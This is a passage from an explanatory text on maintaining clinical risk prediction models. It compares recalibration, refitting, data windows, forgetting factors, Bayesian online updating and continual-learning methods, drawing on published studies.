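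1. Choose a significance level, usually 5%, and fit the intercept update, the intercept-and-slope update and the full refit to the recent patients.
2. Compare the full refit with the current model, using k + 1 degrees of freedom. If the refit is not significantly better, keep the current model and stop.
3. Compare the full refit with the intercept update, using k degrees of freedom. If the refit is not significantly better, adopt the intercept update and stop.
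4. Compare the full refit with the intercept-and-slope update, using k − 1 degrees of freedom. Adopt the refit if it is significantly better, and the intercept-and-slope update otherwise.

The procedure chooses a full refit only if it fits significantly better than every simpler option. Vergouwe and colleagues tried it on a seven-predictor model that identifies slow-growing prostate cancers unlikely to cause harm. These made up 20% of cancers in the original clinical patients but 49% in 278 men from a screening programme. The intercept was off by 2.58, so the predicted odds were wrong by a factor of 13. The refit was significantly better than the current model (p < 0.001) but not the intercept update (p = 0.40), so the procedure changed only the intercept. A full refit would have overfitted, with a calibration slope of 0.86 in new patients, or 0.76 if refitted on only the first 100 men.

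The same caution can leave a real error uncorrected. Step 2 tests for a change in any of k + 1 parameters, so when only the intercept is wrong, it needs stronger evidence than a test of the intercept alone. In 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 10% and a true risk of 7.5%, a test of the intercept alone has nearly an 80% chance of detecting the error, while step 2 has less than a 40% chance for a model with 12 coefficients. If step 2 misses the error, the procedure leaves the model unchanged. A maintainer whose monitoring has already established that the average predicted risk is wrong could reasonably skip step 2 and start from the intercept update.

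With plenty of data, by contrast, the procedure selects a refit for differences that hardly matter. In 2,019 feverish children, it selected a refit of a 12-coefficient model of serious bacterial infection, which raised the c-statistic from 0.76 to 0.77. In small samples from the same data, the procedure kept the original model 65% of the time and refitted it 30% of the time. It also selected a refit for the brain injury model, but after Vergouwe and colleagues corrected for overfitting, the refit explained no more of the variation in outcomes than the intercept-and-slope update.

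*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* applied the procedure to lung transplant data every quarter for six years. Using only the latest quarter's patients, the procedure kept the current model 12 times, recalibrated it seven times and refitted all 15 parameters five times. Neither this strategy nor refitting every quarter did better than recalibrating every quarter.

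### A test that works for any type of model

Closed testing requires a likelihood and a parameter count, and a random forest has no useful parameter count. In 2019, Davis and colleagues published a nonparametric test that compares updates by their predictions instead. It considers five options, from simplest to most complex: keeping the model unchanged, correcting the intercept, correcting the intercept and slope, recalibrating with a flexible curve, and refitting.

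The test draws a bootstrap sample by picking recent patients at random with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. It fits every update to this sample and uses each one to predict the outcomes of the patients left out. The test repeats these steps many times and collects the predictions from each update. Every prediction is for a patient left out of the sample used to fit the update, so an update gains no advantage from fitting noise.

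The test then measures uncertainty with a second round of resampling, repeatedly drawing from the stored predictions and calculating a measure of accuracy, such as the Brier score, for each option. It identifies the most accurate option and recommends the simplest one that is not significantly less accurate.

In simulations, the test generally recommended keeping the model when nothing had changed, no update or a modest recalibration when only the patient mix had changed, an intercept correction when the outcome rate had changed, and a refit when the relation between predictors and outcome had changed. Calibration after the recommended updates was similar to or better than calibration after more complex ones.

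In a small sample, however, few options are significantly worse than the best one, so the test usually selects a simple one. With the 1,000 patients above, correcting the intercept improves the Brier score by about 0.0006, with a standard error of 0.0004. The test would probably keep the current model, even though 75 events against an expected 100 is clear evidence of overprediction. When Davis and colleagues applied the test to two models for Veterans Affairs inpatients, small update sets led to simpler updates than later performance suggested were ideal.

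According to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, the trigger-based strategy in the cardiac catheterisation study described earlier used the same test to choose updates.

### The youth survey study of 2026

Both tests are meant to show how large an update the available data can support. Ma and colleagues measured this directly by fitting several updates with the same limited numbers of labels. They used five American school surveys, conducted every two years from 2015 to 2023. Of the 81,401 students sampled, 68,682 answered whether they had attempted suicide in the past year, and 6,855 reported at least one attempt.

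The score was a logistic regression with 14 predictors, including bullying, sadness, alcohol use and short sleep, but no direct questions about suicide. Ma and colleagues fitted it to the 2015 survey with an L2 (ridge) penalty and then froze it. Its AUC was stable across the four later surveys. The table shows the frozen score's calibration and breaks down the change in the share of students reporting a suicide attempt from its 2015 level of 8.6%.

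| Survey | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | Change in attempts, percentage points | Due to different answers | Due to different risk for the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | −0.27 | 1.00 | −1.19 | +0.37 | −1.55 |
| 2019 | −0.12 | 0.99 | +0.34 | +1.10 | −0.75 |
| 2021 | +0.03 | 1.01 | +1.61 | +1.39 | +0.21 |
| 2023 | −0.15 | 1.01 | +0.90 | +1.92 | −1.01 |

The part due to different answers is the change in the frozen score's average prediction. The part due to different risk is the gap between that average and the average from a model refitted on the later survey. Small residuals make up the rest. The frozen score was accurate in 2021, when attempts had risen most, because nearly all of that rise came with changes in students' answers, which the score already took into account. In 2023 the share of attempts was above its 2015 level, but the score overpredicted because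 students who gave the same answers had a lower risk than before. Raising the intercept to match the rise in attempts would have made the predictions worse.

For each later survey, Ma and colleagues drew 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 labelled students and used them for an intercept update, an intercept-and-slope update and a full refit. They tested each update on students from other sampling areas and repeated the process 50 times. They called a result closely calibrated if the intercept was within 0.10 of zero and the slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. The table gives the percentage of repetitions that met both criteria.

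| Survey | Intercept, 1,000 labels | Intercept and slope, 1,000 | Full refit, 1,000 | Intercept, 2,000 | Intercept, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88% | 84% | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| 2019 | 80% | 76% | 54% | 98% | 100% |
| 2021 | 84% | 72% | 68% | 96% | 100% |
| 2023 | 76% | 66% | 70% | 92% | 98% |

The frozen score already met the rule in 2021, but updating its intercept on 1,000 labels made it fail the rule in 16% of repetitions. Starting from a newer model did not guarantee good calibration either. When Ma and colleagues fitted a model to each survey and applied it to the next, only one of the three models was closely calibrated.

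Refitting performed worst with 250 labels, which included only 19 to 27 attempts. The model has about 30 coefficients, because most predictors have separate categories for yes, no and missing, so there was less than one event per coefficient. The median AUC fell by 0.036 to 0.043 compared with the frozen score. Intercept recalibration had a higher AUC and a lower Brier score than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. A stronger ridge penalty did not solve the problem, and a much weaker one often made it impossible to calculate a calibration slope.

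Two of these results need adjusting before a hospital uses them to decide how many patients to label. Each repetition pooled predictions from five updates, each fitted to its own sample. Pooling lowers the AUC slightly because the five updates have different intercepts. It lowered the AUC even for intercept recalibration, which cannot change how a single model ranks patients. Comparing the refit with intercept recalibration therefore gives a fairer estimate of the harm from refitting, an AUC loss of 0.028 to 0.038.

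Pooling also lets the errors of the five intercepts partly cancel, so the success rates are probably too high for a hospital that updates once. With a simple random sample of 1,000 labels and a Brier score of 0.066, which is typical of these surveys, the standard error of the intercept is about 0.12. A single update would then come within 0.10 of the right value about 58% of the time, compared with about 75% for 2,000 labels and 90% for 4,000.

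The study was also limited because students reported past attempts in the same questionnaire as the predictors, so the score classified past events rather than forecasting future ones. No clinic or school used the score. The survey's response rate fell from 60% in 2015 to 35% in 2023, when the survey also moved from paper to tablets, and some of the apparent drift may come from those changes. Sex, ethnicity and sexual identity were not in the model, and Ma and colleagues did not check calibration by group, so an intercept that was right overall could have been wrong for some students. The calibration slopes were almost exactly 1, and an intercept update repairs this kind of drift best. The results therefore provide little evidence about a score whose predictors have changed weight.

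### Where larger updates did better

PREDICT Breast, which estimates survival after surgery for early breast cancer, is a strong recent case for a full revision. Version 2.2 was predicting far too many deaths. For version 3.0, *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model* re-estimated the effects of all the risk factors, changed the baseline risk and added the year of diagnosis as a predictor. Predicted breast cancer deaths at 5, 10 and 15 years were then within 10% of the observed numbers, including in registries held back for validation.

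Independent data support the new version. Among the Swedish patients in *PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients* (2026), the average gap between predicted and observed risk of death fell from 5.1 to 0.7 percentage points at five years and from 9.8 to 5.1 at ten years. But both studies compared the revision with an uncorrected version 2.2, and the AUC improved only slightly. Recalibrating version 2.2 might have achieved much of the gain, although it could have left errors specific to young women.

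Even a thoroughly revised model may need local recalibration. *Validation of the postoperative prognostication tool PREDICT version 2.2 and 3.0* tested both versions at a cancer hospital in Japan. Among patients with oestrogen-receptor-positive tumours, version 3.0 predicted that 4.5% would die within five years, but 1.2% did. Among those with receptor-negative tumours, it predicted 13.1%, but 4.2% died. Lowering the predicted log-odds of death by about 1.3 for all patients would bring the average prediction in each group close to the observed figure. Only about 50 patients died overall, which is enough to estimate this single adjustment roughly but far too few to refit the model.

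The evidence is mixed for models that predict more than two possible outcomes. In *Simple dichotomous updating methods improved the validity of polytomous prediction models*, van Hoorde, Vergouwe and colleagues (2013) found redevelopment unstable and preferred recalibration, though they allowed that larger samples could justify more extensive updating. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, an extended closed testing procedure selected a refit. The choice matters more for these models because each predictor needs a separate coefficient for every outcome but one, so a refit with three possible outcomes estimates twice as many coefficients as a refit with two.

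Bayesian updating is an intermediate option that combines the old coefficients with the new data. Tanner and Keogh tested it in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*. In a simulation with a new predictor and few new patients, Bayesian updating ranked patients by risk better than refitting or leaving the model alone. Intercept recalibration worked well in smaller samples when the baseline risk had changed. Refitting caused abrupt changes in the estimated effects from one period to the next. In their example with real data, which had a rare outcome, no method was best throughout.

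### Events per parameter and the kind of drift

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* summarises the usual advice, which is to make simple updates when the new data differ slightly from the original data and extensive ones when they differ substantially. The size of the error alone is a poor guide to how much of the model to change. The prostate model's odds were wrong by a factor of 13, and changing one number corrected them. If a treatment removed the extra risk from diabetes, the overall event rate might barely change in a hospital with few diabetic patients, but only revising the diabetes coefficient would correct those patients' predictions.

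The kind of drift determines which updates could work. If the slope is near 1 and the model's error is similar across patient groups, changing the intercept is the first update to try. Ma and colleagues give similar advice, and would consider changing coefficients only if the slope, the Brier score or discrimination has also worsened. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, the Covid-19 study described earlier, every type of update to one of the models greatly improved calibration and produced a similar AUC. Changing only the intercept worked almost as well as changing the slope too. A full refit becomes plausible when several predictors have changed, and the best sign of that is that the refitted model is better at ranking recent patients who were left out of the fitting.

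Whether the hospital has enough data for the update it needs depends on the number of events per parameter. Vergouwe and colleagues simulated updates of the prostate model when nothing had changed, so any change in the coefficients was noise. With 5 events per coefficient, refitting produced an average squared error of 8.0, against 1.0 with closed testing. With 20, the errors were 0.58 and 0.10. More events greatly reduced the error from refitting, but there was no threshold above which it matched closed testing.

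Suppose the hospital with 20,000 admissions a year has 800 kidney injuries a year. Refitting the three-predictor kidney model means estimating four parameters, three coefficients and an intercept, so a year of data provides 200 events per parameter and a month provides about 17. For a model with 60 coefficients, a year provides about 13 events per parameter and a month about one. The small model can therefore be updated in whatever way its fault requires, while the large one should usually just be recalibrated, or have one or two coefficients revised, until more outcomes arrive. Older records would supply more events sooner, but some would predate the drift.

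## How much old data to keep, and whether to update continuously

A longer window of past data contains more events and gives more stable estimates, but it is slower to reflect changes in risk. The best length depends on how fast risk is changing and how many events the hospital records.

If the log-odds of kidney injury fall steadily by 0.2 a year, an intercept estimated on the past year's patients is already 0.1 too high on the day of the update, because it is right for the middle of that year. It also has a random error of about 1 divided by the square root of the number of events. The table shows the two errors combined, as the square root of the sum of their squares, for the hospital with 800 kidney injuries a year and for one with 80.

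| Window | Error from lag | Total error, 800 injuries a year | Total error, 80 injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| 6 months | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.166 |
| 12 months | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.150 |
| 24 months | 0.200 | 0.202 | 0.215 |

The best window is about five months for the larger hospital and ten for the smaller one, which has a tenth of the events but needs a window only twice as long. If risk is stable, the longest window is best for both. A full refit needs a longer window than an intercept update.

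### Forgetting factors

A window counts a patient fully until the day it drops them. A forgetting factor reduces the weight of older data gradually. With a factor of 0.9 per batch, the newest batch has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. The weights add up to

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

The model therefore learns from the equivalent of ten fully weighted batches, however long it has been running. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) uses the same formula and treats anything older as effectively forgotten. This is only a rule of thumb, because batches older than the newest ten still hold 35% of the total weight.

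The effect of a forgetting factor depends on the size of the batch. A factor of 0.9 gives a memory of ten months if applied monthly, but only ten patients if applied after each patient. In a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, a monthly factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a per-patient factor of about 0.99994.

### Yesterday's estimates as today's starting point

Bayesian updating represents each coefficient as a probability distribution, with a best estimate and a variance for its uncertainty. The distribution before the new data is the prior. Combining it with the new data gives the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next update. The maintainer doesn't need the old patients' records, because the prior summarises them.

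Without discounting, the variance shrinks with every batch, so each new batch moves the estimate less than the one before. Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, warn that historical data can anchor the estimates in this way and make predictions inaccurate. The usual remedy is to divide the prior variance by a forgetting factor λ before each update:

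new prior = normal distribution (last estimate, last variance / λ)

When the outcome is uncommon, the maintainer can update the model's intercept using two running totals, the events observed and the events the original model predicted. The ratio of observed to predicted events is the correction to apply to the original risks. At each update, the maintainer multiplies both totals by λ and adds the new month's figures. Suppose the kidney model is right for five years and better care then halves the odds of injury. The correct ratio falls from 1 to about 0.50, and the table shows how quickly the estimate approaches the new value.

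| Months after the change | No discounting | λ = 0.99 per month | λ = 0.9 per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 24 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Without discounting, the model still overpredicts by half after five years of updates. But discounting makes the estimate noisier. Before the change, the ratio has a standard error of about 3% with λ at 0.9 and 1.6% with no discounting. In a hospital with a tenth of the events, the standard errors rise to 9% and 5%.

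Neither factor suits both a stable period and a sudden change. Jenkins and colleagues report a suggestion to use a smaller factor when a sudden change occurs. A related method considers two values of the factor at each update, one that discounts the past and one that does not. If the maintainer knows the date of a change, they can also discard earlier outcomes when estimating the intercept.

Another option is to keep all the data and add calendar time to the equation as a predictor. This removes the lag when risk falls steadily, but the predictions will keep falling if the trend stops. Jenkins and colleagues knew of no healthcare model that had used this method to improve calibration.

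### Windows and intervals after lung transplantation

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021), Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel tested five strategies: never updating, closed testing, updating the intercept, updating the intercept and slope, and refitting. They varied both the window of data used for updating and the interval between updates. They fitted a model of death within a year of lung transplantation to American patients from 2007 to 2009, then tracked its performance over 10,948 transplants from 2010 to 2015. Mortality fell from 17.8% in the first period to 13.2% in the second.

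In one set of comparisons, the model was updated every quarter using the latest one, two, four or eight quarters of data. The table shows the resulting calibration slopes, which should be 1. Without updates, the slope was 0.79.

| Strategy | Numbers estimated | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 1 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
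| Closed testing | 0 to 15 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

Recalibration was the least sensitive to the length of the window because it estimates only one or two numbers. An average quarter had 60 deaths, which is enough to estimate those roughly but gives a refit only four deaths per parameter. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had the large rise in creatinine that the model uses as a predictor, so a refit on any of those quarters alone could not estimate its effect. The Brier score was 0.113 for every window with either form of recalibration, while with refitting it improved from 0.118 to 0.113 as the window grew.

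In the other set of comparisons, the model was updated every three months, six months, year or two years, using only the data since the last update. Results with recalibration again changed little, although calibration was somewhat worse at the two-year interval. According to the paper's abstract, more frequent updating gave better results whatever the strategy, but the paper's figures for refitting show the opposite. Refitting every three months gave a Brier score of 0.118, no better than never updating, while refitting every two years gave 0.114.

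A team that wants to refit should reuse old data instead of waiting for new data to accumulate. When each refit used two years of data, the calibration slope was 0.76 for quarterly refits, whose data overlapped, and 0.57 for refits two years apart.

The study updated the model faster than a hospital could. It tested each quarter's update on the next quarter's patients, but a hospital would have to wait a year to learn who had survived, so even the shortest window would contain patients from at least a year earlier. The model also ranked patients poorly, with an AUC of about 0.60 at best, so the results may differ for a stronger model.

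### Updating a model that was still right

In a 2023 study of survival models, Tanner and Keogh simulated data in which the event rate stayed at 5% a year and the relation between predictors and outcome did not change, so the model needed no update. Each of the 600 simulated datasets had 10,000 people for developing the model, followed by five quarters of new data. After refitting, intercept recalibration or Bayesian updating, the model ranked patients about as well as before, but its calibration was worse than without an update.

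This result is expected because short windows contain few events. At an event rate of 5% a year, the original model was fitted to about 500 events. A quarter of follow-up on 10,000 people adds about 125, so an intercept re-estimated from that quarter alone is less precise than the one it replaces. In another version of the simulation, 1,000 new patients joined each month, many with only a month or two of follow-up, which gives about 25 events a quarter. As described earlier, the same thing happened to the frozen survey score of Ma and colleagues in 2021.

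Updating did help when risk was changing. As the event rate fell from 5% to 2% a year, the calibration of the unchanged model got steadily worse, while all the methods that updated the model quarterly kept calibration near ideal, with little difference between them. Models updated only once did well in some quarters and badly in others.

A Bayesian prior helped most clearly when a new treatment arrived and data were scarce. In one scenario, older people and those with a particular illness received the treatment first. A quarterly refit was possible in only 5% to 32% of the simulated datasets, because too few treated patients with the illness had events. Bayesian updating could still use the earlier estimates, and its calibration intercepts stayed between −0.04 and 0.02, compared with −0.45 to −0.85 for refitting.

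Tanner and Keogh used a forgetting factor of 0.9 and found that any value from 0.50 to 0.99 performed about equally well. The value made little difference because the factor applied only to the predictors' coefficients, while the drift scenarios changed only the baseline risk, which the model estimated almost afresh each quarter. There is little reason to expect the same result if a maintainer applies one factor to the whole model or if the predictors' weights are changing.

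Their design suggests a good compromise, which is to estimate the intercept from mostly recent data and the coefficients from a longer period. The overall event rate often changes faster than the predictors' effects, and estimating it takes far fewer events.

### Windows in a pandemic

Tanner and Keogh also updated a model of the risk of catching and dying from Covid-19, using the records of a million British adults. They recalibrated it on data from August to October 2020, when deaths were rare, and tested it on the following winter's wave. The calibration intercept was 3.16, which means there were roughly 24 times as many deaths as predicted. The original model, from the first wave, had an intercept of 0.56. Recent data are a poor guide when risk rises and falls in waves, because the next few months may be more like an earlier wave than the months just before them.

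The refitted and Bayesian models had intercepts of −0.04 and −0.01 in the same test. Unlike the recalibrated model, they included local case rates as a predictor, which probably explains much of the difference. Including case rates lets predictions change as the epidemic does, which no choice of data window can achieve. But in the next period both models overpredicted, with intercepts of about −1.1, and the original model was the best calibrated.

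*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022) addressed an easier problem, because it predicted 28-day survival only for patients already in hospital with Covid-19. The study developed three models on 7,346 patients admitted to New York hospitals in the first weeks of the pandemic, then tested them on 25,677 later admissions up to April 2022. Survival was 77% among the early patients and 89% among the later ones.

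After every 500 patients, the software moved its 2,000-patient window forward by 500 and calculated the integrated calibration index, the average gap between predicted and observed risk along the calibration curve. If the gap exceeded 3 percentage points, the software updated the model on that window. A window covered a little under two months at the average admission rate, but less time during a wave and more during a lull.

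Without updates, the average gap was 11 to 12 percentage points for all three models. Every method that used the threshold reduced it to about 1.4 to 2.1 points. Continuous updating brought no advantage here. A Bayesian version of the logistic regression, which updated at every step regardless of the gap, had a gap of 2.4 points, compared with 1.5 points for recalibrating the intercept and slope at the threshold.

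The updated models performed similarly across the waves, although mortality fell from 16% in the period the study assigns to the alpha variant to 10% in the delta period and 8.5% in the omicron period. Over a wide range of thresholds, the original models had a negative net benefit, while the updated models generally had a positive one.

The simulation properly accounted for delayed outcomes by waiting 28 days before using an updated model. Removing that wait made performance look better than a hospital could achieve. One source of optimism remains, because the researchers chose the window size and the 3-point threshold using data up to November 2021, which covers most of the test period.

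A later study found a similarly short window best for a different kind of model. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (2025) updated a neural network that predicts death among inpatients at seven Toronto hospitals. It compared windows of 7 to 270 days with training on all data to date. Updating every 120 days on the latest 60 days of data worked best. However, the test period included the start of the pandemic and lasted only 18 months, enough for about four such updates, so these results are a weak basis for choosing a schedule or window at other hospitals.

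### BLR and MarBLR

Updating after every patient raises the worry that a run of unusual outcomes will make a good model worse. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, designed two methods with a mathematical limit on that harm. Both leave the deployed model unchanged and revise its output. The simplest version is the intercept-and-slope update from the previous section, where s is the deployed model's score on the log-odds scale and p is the revised risk:

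logit p = θ₀ + θ₁ × s

The revision proceeds one patient at a time:

1. A patient arrives, and the software calculates the revised risk, averaging over the plausible values of θ₀ and θ₁.
2. The patient's outcome becomes known.
3. Bayes' theorem updates the distribution of θ₀ and θ₁, which becomes the prior for the next patient.

Larger versions add patient variables to the equation, or the score of a second model that the hospital keeps refitting.

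Bayesian logistic regression (BLR) assumes that the correct values of θ₀ and θ₁ never change, so it gives old outcomes as much weight as new ones. The Markov variant, MarBLR, assumes a small probability α that the correct values shift by a random amount before each patient. Older outcomes therefore become less informative about the current values, which has an effect similar to a forgetting factor.

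### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns a patient's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. For the woman with a predicted risk of 19%, the loss is 1.66 if her kidneys fail and 0.21 if they do not. Feng and colleagues define Type I regret as the amount by which the revised model's average loss exceeds that of the original, unrevised model. For BLR, leaving out constants, it is at most

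(d / T) × ln(1 + T / d)

where d is the number of revised parameters and T the number of patients. With two parameters, this is 0.022 after 500 patients and 0.003 after 5,000. With 12 parameters, it is 0.090 after 500 patients, which is large when a correct model of a 4% risk has an average loss of only about 0.17. The limit therefore says most about small revisions over long periods.

The proof makes no assumption about how patients or their risks change. A maintainer can tighten the limit on Type I regret by choosing a prior closer to the original model, but the revision then learns more slowly. Feng and colleagues also prove a limit on Type II regret, the shortfall against the best series of revisions chosen in hindsight. MarBLR can follow a changing target more closely, but its limit on Type I regret has an extra term that does not shrink towards zero as patients accumulate.

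The guarantee covers the average loss over the whole period, so the revised model can still perform poorly for part of it. Suppose the guarantee limits the excess loss to 5% over 10,000 patients. The revised model could have a 50% higher loss than the original for 1,000 consecutive patients and match it for the other 9,000. It could do even worse for those 1,000 if it did better than the original for the rest.

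Such stretches occurred in the simulations. Calibration error rose sharply at the start, when the methods had data on few patients. In another test, the researchers switched to refitting the second model on only the latest 30 patients, and the combined predictions got worse before the software reduced that model's weight. A hospital using BLR or MarBLR still needs to monitor recent performance and be able to switch back to the original model.

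The limit also applies to an average across patients, so it does not protect any particular group. In a simulation where 20% of patients belonged to a minority group, letting MarBLR recalibrate the two groups differently lowered the minority's calibration error from 0.59 to 0.50 but raised the majority's from 0.18 to 0.23. Guaranteeing a limit for each group requires running the method separately for each, and the limit takes longer to become useful for a small group.

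### Eight years of COPD predictions

Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 108,002 admissions to a San Francisco health system between 2012 and 2020. The model predicted a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which became less common over time. The original model's calibration error, on an index where 0 is perfect, averaged 1.53. Recalibration with BLR reduced it to 0.69, and with MarBLR to 0.45.

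Feng and colleagues consider BLR sufficient in most settings, because it performed about as well as MarBLR in their simulations. But each simulation covered only 500 patients, too few for old data to slow BLR's adaptation much. The gap was larger in the COPD data, as one would expect when risk keeps falling for years and a method doesn't discount old data. For a model that will run that long, MarBLR or a forgetting factor seems safer.

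Combining the original model with one refitted every 270 admissions raised the average AUC from 0.904 to about 0.925. Most of that gain probably came from having more data rather than from adapting to drift, since the original model was trained on only 92 patients with COPD. The refitted model alone had an AUC of 0.924 but was less well calibrated than the combination.

### After every patient or in batches

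Continuous updating has little advantage over monthly updating. If old data are not discounted, Bayes' theorem gives the same answer whether a month's outcomes are added one at a time or together, so the only disadvantage of monthly updates is that the model can be up to a month out of date. If the log-odds fall by 0.2 a year, a month's delay adds at most 0.017 to the error, far less than the random error in either hospital's intercept. Jenkins and colleagues describe a study that updated its model after every 250, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 patients and found that the choice of interval made little difference.

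Delayed outcomes reduce the gain further. Feng and colleagues describe BLR and MarBLR as updating on each patient's outcome before the next patient arrives. With a 30-day outcome, the updates would always be a month behind. If the software learned from patients whose outcomes had been prevented by treatment, the guarantee would apply to the wrong target.

A continuously updated model is also harder to validate. Jenkins and colleagues point out that by the time users see the results of a validation, the model has already changed. They argue for evidence about the whole updating system, including its future versions. One method is to record every prediction before its outcome can influence the model, then assess those predictions together. This shows how well the system has worked so far, but a new version may still be faulty.

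For most hospital models, monthly or quarterly updates are frequent enough, and staff can examine a fixed version before it is used in patient care. Updating after every patient makes more sense when outcomes arrive within hours, events are plentiful and risk can change within days.

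## What continual learning research offers clinical models

Most of the updates described so far change a few numbers in a regression equation. A neural network that processes X-rays or long hospital records may have millions of weights, and training it further on new patients can make its predictions worse for other patients. Continual learning, the study of models that learn from a changing stream of data, developed largely to address this problem.

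### How a neural network forgets

Suppose a maintainer continues training the three-predictor kidney model by gradient descent, using only patients without diabetes. The diabetes coefficient stays at 0.7, because D is 0 for these patients and so the coefficient doesn't affect their predictions. A neural network instead combines diabetes, age and creatinine into intermediate values, called hidden units, and combines those into a risk. Training it on patients without diabetes changes hidden units that diabetic patients' predictions also depend on, and the data include no diabetic patients to correct the resulting errors.

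Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. Experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed drastic forgetting after only a little training on new data. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues had expected the effects of many small weight changes on earlier tasks to mostly cancel out, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). The same network can learn both old and new material when it trains on them mixed together, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity.

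In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on medical text. They trained a language model with 222 million weights on ten datasets, one after another, for tasks such as answering research questions and finding drug interactions. After the tenth dataset, average accuracy across all ten was between 19% and 36%, depending on the order of the datasets. Training on all ten together gave 75% to 77%.

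Preventing a network from forgetting also limits what it can learn. If its weights cannot change, it keeps its old abilities but learns nothing new, and the more freely they change, the more it forgets. This trade-off is known as the stability–plasticity dilemma.

### Three kinds of change

*Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) sorts problems by whether the model is given each case's task at prediction time and, if not, whether it has to infer the task.

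In domain-incremental learning, the prediction task stays the same but the setting changes. A model that detects tuberculosis on X-rays might start at one hospital and then have to handle the scanners and patients of three others. Routine updates to a risk model are usually of this kind.

In class-incremental learning, the list of possible answers grows. When Covid-19 appeared, an X-ray model that distinguished several lung diseases had to add it and tell it apart from the others. *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers generally consider this the hardest case.

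In task-incremental learning, a model learns distinct tasks and is always told which one to perform. A hospital might train its kidney injury network to predict readmission as well, and a doctor's request would specify which prediction to make. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that using a separate network for each task avoids forgetting entirely, so a shared network is worthwhile only if it is more accurate or uses fewer computing resources.

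### What each family of methods keeps

The main families differ in what they keep from earlier training, which also determines what they mean for patient privacy.

| Family | What it keeps | Extra computation | Patient data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty | Old weights and an importance value for each | Importance values after each round of training | No records after the importance values are calculated |
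| Stored replay | A sample of old cases | Training on old and new cases together | Identifiable records may have to be kept for years |
| Generated replay | A model that produces artificial cases | Training and running the generator | No records, but the generator may reproduce details of real patients |
| Distillation | A copy of the old model | Running both models on each training case | No old records |
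| Adapters | The original network and a small module for each setting | Training the module, and sometimes choosing between modules | No old records, unless choosing a module requires stored examples |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known weight penalty. Bappi, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *HCLmNet*, use it in a model of lung cancer survival and give its loss function:

loss = loss on new data + λ × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

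θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before the update, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the weight affected predictions on the old data. It is the average, over the old cases, of the squared gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weight.

Suppose again that a new treatment removes the extra risk from diabetes, so the correct coefficient falls from 0.7 to 0. If the old and new data are equally informative about it, EWC with λ at 0.5 gives a coefficient of 0.35, close to the result of Bayesian updating without discounting. With λ at 5, the coefficient is 0.64, so the model keeps nearly all of the old effect even though the treatment has removed it.

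The penalty can also fail to protect parameters that a hospital wants to keep. Patients without diabetes contribute nothing to the diabetes coefficient's Fisher information, so in a hospital with few diabetic patients the average across patients is small and the coefficient can change with little penalty. A weight that matters only for a rare disease gets little protection for the same reason.

Replay mixes old cases into each batch of new ones. Bappi and colleagues keep a memory of 500 patients, chosen by reservoir sampling, which gives every patient seen so far the same chance of being included. Kidney injury occurs in 4% of admissions, so a memory of that size would hold about 20 events. Maintainers can store more patients with the outcome, but the network will learn from an inflated event rate and overpredict unless they recalibrate it. A related method, GEM, uses the stored cases to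 block any weight change that would increase the error on them.

Distillation penalises the new model for giving different predictions from the old one. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a yes-or-no outcome is

p_old × ln(p_old / p_new) + (1 − p_old) × ln((1 − p_old) / (1 − p_new))

If the old model gives the 80-year-old woman a 19% risk and the new one gives her 10%, the penalty is 0.037. If the two models agree, it is 0. The penalty is the same whether the new prediction is a mistake or a correction.

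Adapters leave the original network frozen and add small trainable layers, with one set for each hospital or task. New training cannot overwrite what the original network learned because its layers do not change. However, the software must have a way to select the correct adapter.

The table shows how examples of these methods did on the ten text datasets. Each range covers the eight training orders.

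| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Further training with no protection | 19–36% |
| EWC | 41–56% |
| Generated replay | 48–55% |
| Stored replay | 58–64% |
| GEM | 67–74% |
| Adapters | 72–73% |
| Training on all data together | 75–77% |

Zeng and colleagues also found that adapters retained the most for the computing time they used. But the results depended on the underlying language model. In a shorter test with one training order, switching to a different one lowered GEM's accuracy from 69% to 38% and the adapters' from 68% to 60%. The tests used text tasks with clear boundaries between them, so the ranking is only a rough guide for a model that predicts patients' risks.

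### Chest X-rays from several hospitals

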